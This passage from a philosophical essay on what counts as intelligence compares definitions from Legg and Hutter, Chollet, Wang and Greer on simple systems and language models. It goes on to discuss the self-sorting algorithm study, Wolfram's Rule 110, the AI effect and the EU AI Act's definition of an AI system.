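A better reply is that she still adapts, though only for a short time. She looks at a new position, tries a line of play in her head, sees that it loses a bishop, and tries something else. Her knowledge and time are both insufficient, since she does not know the best move in advance and has only limited time to look for it. She therefore meets Wang's definition during each game. A language model can meet it in a similar way. Its developers usually fix the numbers that training produced before they release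 it, so it may learn nothing lasting from its users, but it can use what someone told it earlier in the conversation.

This reply still excludes the square-root program, even though that program also tries something, detects an error and tries again. Unlike the chess master, the program has a method that is certain to work. For any positive number, Newton's method will get as close to the root as one likes, so the program's knowledge is sufficient from the start and it only has to carry out the steps.

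Legg and Hutter's definition handles her case most easily, because it measures how well an agent does, not whether it is still learning. She would do badly in environments that require her to remember something for days, but well in many others. However, Block's table also does well by this measure, which is a problem for their definition.

A definition could combine the two approaches by requiring a system to succeed at a wide variety of tasks and to work out answers that it does not already have. This would exclude the statement, the chip, the square-root program, the thermostat and the table, but still include the chess master. However, the definition would no longer be purely behavioural, because nobody can tell from the table's replies that they were all stored in advance.

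The following table shows which of the six systems meet each definition. The entries for breadth are degrees, since no system scores zero on Legg and Hutter's measure. The entries for the language model are estimates. "Only in behaviour" means the system acts as if it met the definition, but does so by looking up its answers.

| System | Proposition 1 | Breadth (Legg and Hutter) | Learning (Chollet) | Adaptation (Wang) | Precedent | Greer's final definition |
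|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then-else statement | Yes | Very low | No | No | No | No |
| Memory chip | Yes | Very low | No | No | No | No, unless it keeps track of its errors |
| Square-root program | Yes | Very low | No | No | No | Yes, if "aware" has an undemanding sense |
| Thermostat | Yes | Very low | No | No | No | No, since it never changes its rule |
| Table of every conversation | Yes | High | No | Only in behaviour | Only in behaviour | Only in behaviour |
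| Language model | Yes, except when it makes mistakes | High | Yes, but it needs a lot of training | Yes, within a conversation | Yes | Partly, since it does not always notice its failures |

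## Is there a boundary between intelligent and unintelligent systems, or only degrees?

Under the conformity definition, almost everything counts as intelligent unless it is broken. One could object that the label is therefore of little use for distinguishing between working systems.

Greer's possible defence is his suggestion that a rock might have "very small levels" of intelligence and unintelligence, and human beings much larger ones. Choi makes a similar claim about his own measure, intelligence density, which he says is graded like temperature, so that every physical system has some value of it. The fact that even ice cubes have a temperature is not considered an objection to the concept. Physicists can say that liquid helium, which boils at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the surface of the Sun, at about 5,800, both have a temperature without implying that helium is hot.

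A property that everything has can still be informative if we say how much of it each thing has. Telling someone about to get into a bath that the water has a temperature is useless, but telling her that it is 50 °C will stop her from getting in. Proposition 1 only supports statements like the first, which say that a thing has the property but not how much.

Temperature also has a common scale for very different things. If a cup of tea and an iron bar touch, heat flows from the hotter one to the colder one, whatever they are made of, so a single number is enough to compare them. The conformity definition has no such scale, because it measures each entity against its own model. Greer's separate formula for comparing two systems does not provide one either, since it can rank a system that is always wrong above a surgeon who is always right.

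### Thresholds, scales and tools

One way to draw a line is to set a threshold, as Kagan and colleagues do for agency by requiring that a system's rules change as a result of what it has done. They base the threshold on a system's mechanism because they think behavioural definitions are circular. If we infer agency only from behaviour, behaviour becomes the mark of agency, and we can no longer tell an imitation from the real thing. Their threshold excludes the thermostat without requiring us to work out how much agency a dog has, but it is only a necessary condition, so meeting it doesn't establish that a system has agency.

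*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) draws the boundary between living and algorithmic systems, and concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and never will be. Applied to intelligence, that boundary would exclude both the if-then-else statement and GPT-6.2 Astra. Explaining the enormous difference between those two would require a further distinction.

A scale avoids having to choose a cut-off. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) treat biological intelligence as efficiency in searching for solutions, and hope that this will resolve a deadlock over whether very simple organisms have cognition. For example, someone who looks for one name among a million in a telephone directory by reading from the first page will read about 500,000 names on average. If she opens the book in the middle, decides which half contains the name,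 and keeps halving, she needs at most 20 looks. That is 25,000 times fewer, a ratio that one could in principle compare across very different searches. However, a program of a few lines can do the halving, and it saves more work the longer the directory is, so efficiency in one search doesn't guarantee that a system can do anything else.

A scale can also contain a threshold, as when water cools gradually but freezes at 0 °C. Choi's view has such a threshold, since he holds that the difference between memorising and knowing is not a matter of degree. The problem is that his distinction counts a program that merely copies its input as knowing.

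Russell and Norvig describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. Their clock can be thought of equally well as an agent or as an inanimate object, and they even treat a calculator's square-root function as an agent that perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly questions whether goals are ready-made facts to be found. It identifies problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them in a system's internal states, and notes that both methods assume that the possible goals can be listed.

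On the tool view, calling a thermostat an agent is harmless because it is only a way of describing the thermostat. But this view can't be used to defend Greer's Proposition 1, under which an entity that behaves correctly actually has intelligence. The tool view only justifies talking as if an entity were intelligent when that is convenient. For an if-then-else statement it hardly ever is, since the code is already the shortest and clearest description of what the statement will do.

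### Numbers that sort themselves

Some biologists would object that even a simple program may have abilities that nobody has looked for. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, tested this on standard methods for putting numbers in order. Following the psychologist William James, they use "intelligence" to mean some degree of skill in reaching a goal despite obstacles. Romeo, who will find a way round a wall to reach Juliet, has more of this skill than two magnets that just press against a piece of wood between them.

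Normally a single program looks at the whole list and moves the numbers around. Zhang and colleagues instead made each number run its own small program, much as the cells of an embryo arrange themselves without a supervisor. (If experimenters scramble the face of a tadpole, its features still move to the right places as it becomes a frog.) They used three rules:

- *Bubble sort*: a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is bigger.
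- *Insertion sort*: a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, but only once all the numbers to its left are in order.
- *Selection sort*: a number aims for the leftmost position and swaps with whatever is there if it is smaller. If not, it aims one place further right.

All three rules sorted lists of 100 numbers. Zhang and colleagues then "froze" some of the numbers to represent damaged cells. Some frozen numbers could not start a swap but could be moved by others, and some could not move at all. The self-sorting lists ended up with fewer errors than the lists sorted by traditional programs. An error is a number smaller than the one before it. The table shows the average number of errors when the frozen numbers could not move at all.

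| Damaged numbers | Bubble sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

One could work out roughly these results from the rules. In bubble sort, a damaged number that can't move acts as a wall, because the others only swap with their neighbours. Each side is sorted separately, so the largest number on the left ends up just before the wall and the smallest on the right just after it. The order usually breaks in both places, which makes two errors. In selection sort, numbers can jump over the wall, so only the damaged number ends up out of place, which makes one error.

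### Going backwards to get ahead

Zhang and colleagues claim that the lists show "delayed gratification", temporarily moving away from their goal to get closer to it later. They measure progress by "sortedness", the percentage of numbers that are larger than the one before, with the first number always counted as in order. They score delayed gratification by comparing each fall in sortedness with the rise that follows it. When three numbers were damaged instead of none, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.37 for bubble sort and from 1.1 to 1.19 for insertion sort. Selection sort showed no clear trend. The researchers conclude that bubble sort and insertion sort backtrack more when there are obstacles, although neither contains any instruction to do so or to check whether a move has worked.

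Whether these lists go backwards depends on how one measures progress, as a list of four numbers shows:

| Step | List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| Swap 4 and 1 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| Swap 2 and 1 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
| Swap 4 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

The last column counts every pair in which the larger number comes first, including pairs that are far apart. This count falls at every step, even after the first swap, when sortedness also falls and the list seems to go backwards. In bubble sort and insertion sort the count has to fall, because each swap puts two neighbours in the right order and removes exactly one such pair. By this measure neither method ever goes backwards, with or without damaged numbers. When a number can't move at all, both methods are also more like the magnets than like Romeo, since the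 other numbers never get past it. In selection sort they do get past it, but that is the method without a clear trend.

### Clusters that nobody programmed

Zhang and colleagues also mixed the rules within a list. In one mixture, some numbers followed bubble sort and the others selection sort, and neither rule took account of which rule other numbers followed. The chance that two neighbours followed the same rule was 50% at the start and again once the list was in order, but it peaked at 72% in between. As a control, they gave the numbers two labels but the same rule, and the chance that two neighbours had the same label peaked at 65%. They write that numbers with the same rule act as though they had a strong affinity for each other.

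Differences in speed alone can produce clusters, as when fast and slow runners separate in a marathon without caring who runs alongside them. Zhang and colleagues tested an explanation of this sort. Selection sort needs only about 1,100 swaps to put a list in order, while the other two methods need about 2,450 to 2,480, so numbers that follow selection sort might reach the right region first. The clusters would later break up because every number has to end in its exact place. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with lists that contained each value ten times, so that equal numbers could stay in any order. The clusters now lasted to the end in both mixtures that included selection sort, which supports the explanation. It doesn't obviously cover the mixture of bubble sort and insertion sort. These two methods are about equally fast, but their mixture still reached 65%, against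 61% in the control. Zhang and colleagues say that there is "no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules.

Hall (2026) criticised Levin's claims about this work in the podcast episode *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*. The forum user vladiim took up the criticism in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, objecting that letting each number act for itself replaces the original algorithm with many small agents that follow local rules, and that people have known for decades that such agents can produce complicated patterns. The objection is fair for the clusters, which could not occur if one program moved all the numbers. It is less damaging to the rest of the study, because Zhang and colleagues also found delayed gratification, as they measure it, in the traditional versions.

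The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave a more sympathetic interpretation in a recorded conversation, Thoughtforms Life's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*. Levin asked whether numbers might "prefer" neighbours with the same rule because these are more predictable. Friston thought one could justifiably describe the numbers as making inferences about their neighbours, but he treated this description as optional. One can also describe the process as self-organisation, without any goals.

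Calling the clusters "unexpected" describes the observers, who had not predicted them. If a student had worked them out in advance, the numbers would have made exactly the same moves. Surprise therefore can't make a system intelligent, although it is a good reason to study the system further. The low number of errors in damaged lists, by contrast, is a fact about the algorithm, whether or not anyone expected it.

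Zhang and colleagues also argue on evolutionary grounds that intelligence comes in degrees, rather than being something that things simply have or lack. They point out that brains developed gradually from simpler systems, through many intermediate forms. This does make a sharp boundary unlikely, but it does not show that rocks and if-then-else statements have a little intelligence. They may have none, just as the far end of a plain is not a low mountain even if the plain rises into a mountain too gradually for anyone to say where the mountain begins.

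There is also a practical argument for being generous in attributing intelligence. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who treat a capable system as a dumb machine may miss useful ways of controlling it, though crediting a system with too much intelligence wastes effort. This is a good reason to run experiments on simple systems, but the results may or may not support calling them intelligent.

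### Simple rules that can compute anything

The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram goes further than the sorting study does. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he investigated rows of black and white cells that change colour according to fixed rules. In one of these, Rule 110, each cell looks only at itself and its two neighbours:

- A white cell turns black if the cell on its right is black. Otherwise it stays white.
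- A black cell turns white if both of its neighbours are black. Otherwise it stays black.

If we write 1 for black and 0 for white and start with a single black cell, the first rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101 and 11111. The pattern soon becomes very complicated. Wolfram's assistant Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is *universal*. This means that its two if-then-else statements, applied repeatedly across a long enough row with a suitable starting pattern, can carry out any computation that a computer can, though usually very slowly.

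Wolfram's *principle of computational equivalence* is that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. If he is right, the weather, a human brain and Rule 110 are equally sophisticated in this sense. He takes seriously the old saying that the weather has a mind of its own. The principle is a bold hypothesis, not a theorem, partly because "obviously simple" has no exact meaning.

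Even if Wolfram's principle is true, it gives Greer only one step of the long scale he wants, with simple things at the bottom and people at the top. A single if-then-else statement is obviously simple, so it falls below Wolfram's line. The principle puts everything above the line on the same level, so it cannot explain why human beings should rank higher than a row of coloured cells.

Universality is also different from intelligence. Rule 110 could run a program that plays excellent chess, but only if someone first wrote the program into the starting row. With most starting rows it would do nothing useful. Choi makes the same point with his measure. A universal computer with no program has only one output, so its density is zero, like a rock's. A system can also be good at something difficult without being universal. AlphaGo's network plays Go very well, even though it always does a fixed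 amount of calculation before it proposes a move and so could not run an arbitrary program.

### When an explanation takes the intelligence away

Wolfram and the sorting study describe simple rules in mental terms, but people also stop using such terms for machines once they know how the machines work. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in 1961 that "intelligence" seemed to mean little more than performances that people respect but do not understand. Researchers now speak of the *AI effect*, in which a machine learns to do something that used to seem intelligent, such as playing chess or planning a route, and people then decide that the task never needed intelligence.

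Understanding how a system works can't be a sufficient reason not to call it intelligent. If neuroscientists one day explained every step in a surgeon's thinking, she would still be just as good at diagnosing appendicitis. If intelligence disappeared on being explained, she would be intelligent to her patients and unintelligent to the neuroscientists. The verdict would then depend on what the observer happens to know, which is also the problem with judging intelligence by surprise.

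An explanation can still be relevant if it changes what we expect the system to do next. Learning ELIZA's rules lowers our expectations, but learning how Newton's method works makes us more confident in the square-root program, because we can see that it will also work for numbers nobody has tried.

People who play chess very well tend to have other abilities too, so it was reasonable to treat good chess as evidence of them. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing else, so people were right to stop treating good chess as evidence of a wide range of abilities in machines. They had learned that a machine can play chess well without having other abilities, which is no reason to rate Deep Blue's chess any lower.

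A person could have good reason to think an if-then-else statement very limited without knowing how it works. If the statement were sealed in a box, a customer who typed numbers into it for a week would find that it accepts some, rejects others and does nothing else. This counts against a reply Greer could make, that people dismiss the statement only because they can see how it works.

### A boundary in European law

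Lawmakers have to draw a boundary, because a law about AI must define what it covers. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system must have some autonomy, but it does not have to adapt once it is in use. A recital, an introductory passage that explains the law, adds that the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". On that wording, the cash machine's if-then-else statement is not an AI system.

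The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which it first issued in February of that year and put into final form on 29 July, explain where the line falls. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. They leave out several kinds of system:

| Kind of system | Examples | Reason for leaving it out |
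|---|---|---|
| Basic data processing | A database search for everyone who bought a product last month; an ordinary spreadsheet | It follows explicit instructions, without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula | It applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule performs just as well |
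| Improvements to established optimisation methods | Machine learning that speeds up a physics simulation | It may infer, but does not go beyond basic data processing |

Most of our simple systems are clearly not intelligent. A memory chip and an ordinary thermostat do only what people have specified, and the square-root program follows a centuries-old method.

The line is much less clear for more capable programs. The European Commission's guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they draw conclusions from knowledge that doctors have encoded as rules. The guidelines also list searching as one way such systems can reason. Yet a chess program also searches, and its evaluation formula encodes what people know about chess. The guidelines later mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" based on predefined rules, without explaining how to tell these from the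 expert systems that count as AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), written by lawyers, calls it unclear why some systems "infer" and others only "infer in a narrow manner". It says the guidelines seem to exclude basic rules and include complex ones.

A version of the AI effect appears in the guidelines. The European Commission treats many years of established use as one sign that a system does not go beyond basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that length of use should be irrelevant. It also argued that logistic regression, an old statistical method that the guidelines mention in this connection, falls within the Act when an authority uses it to decide who is eligible for public benefits. This seems right, because a claimant who is wrongly refused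 is no better off if the method is old. The wording about long use remained in the final text.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change the Act's definition of an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the same wording as before. The Omnibus was due to enter into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes new draft guidelines, but these cover high-risk systems and transparency, not the definition.

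The legal definition of an AI system determines which systems the EU AI Act can apply to, but the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The definition was not meant to rank systems by intelligence and would do so badly, since it can exclude a chess program that beats every human player and include a modest spam filter.

Suppose that a programmer writes a rule that sends every email containing the word "lottery" and a link to the junk folder, while another company's program learns the same rule from thousands of emails that people have labelled. The Act doesn't cover the first filter but probably covers the second, unless a regulator decides that a basic statistical rule would have done as well. A law can sensibly treat them differently, because somebody chose the first rule and can be asked to justify it, whereas perhaps nobody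 chose the second. But the two filters sort every email identically, and once the second has stopped learning, they have the same abilities.
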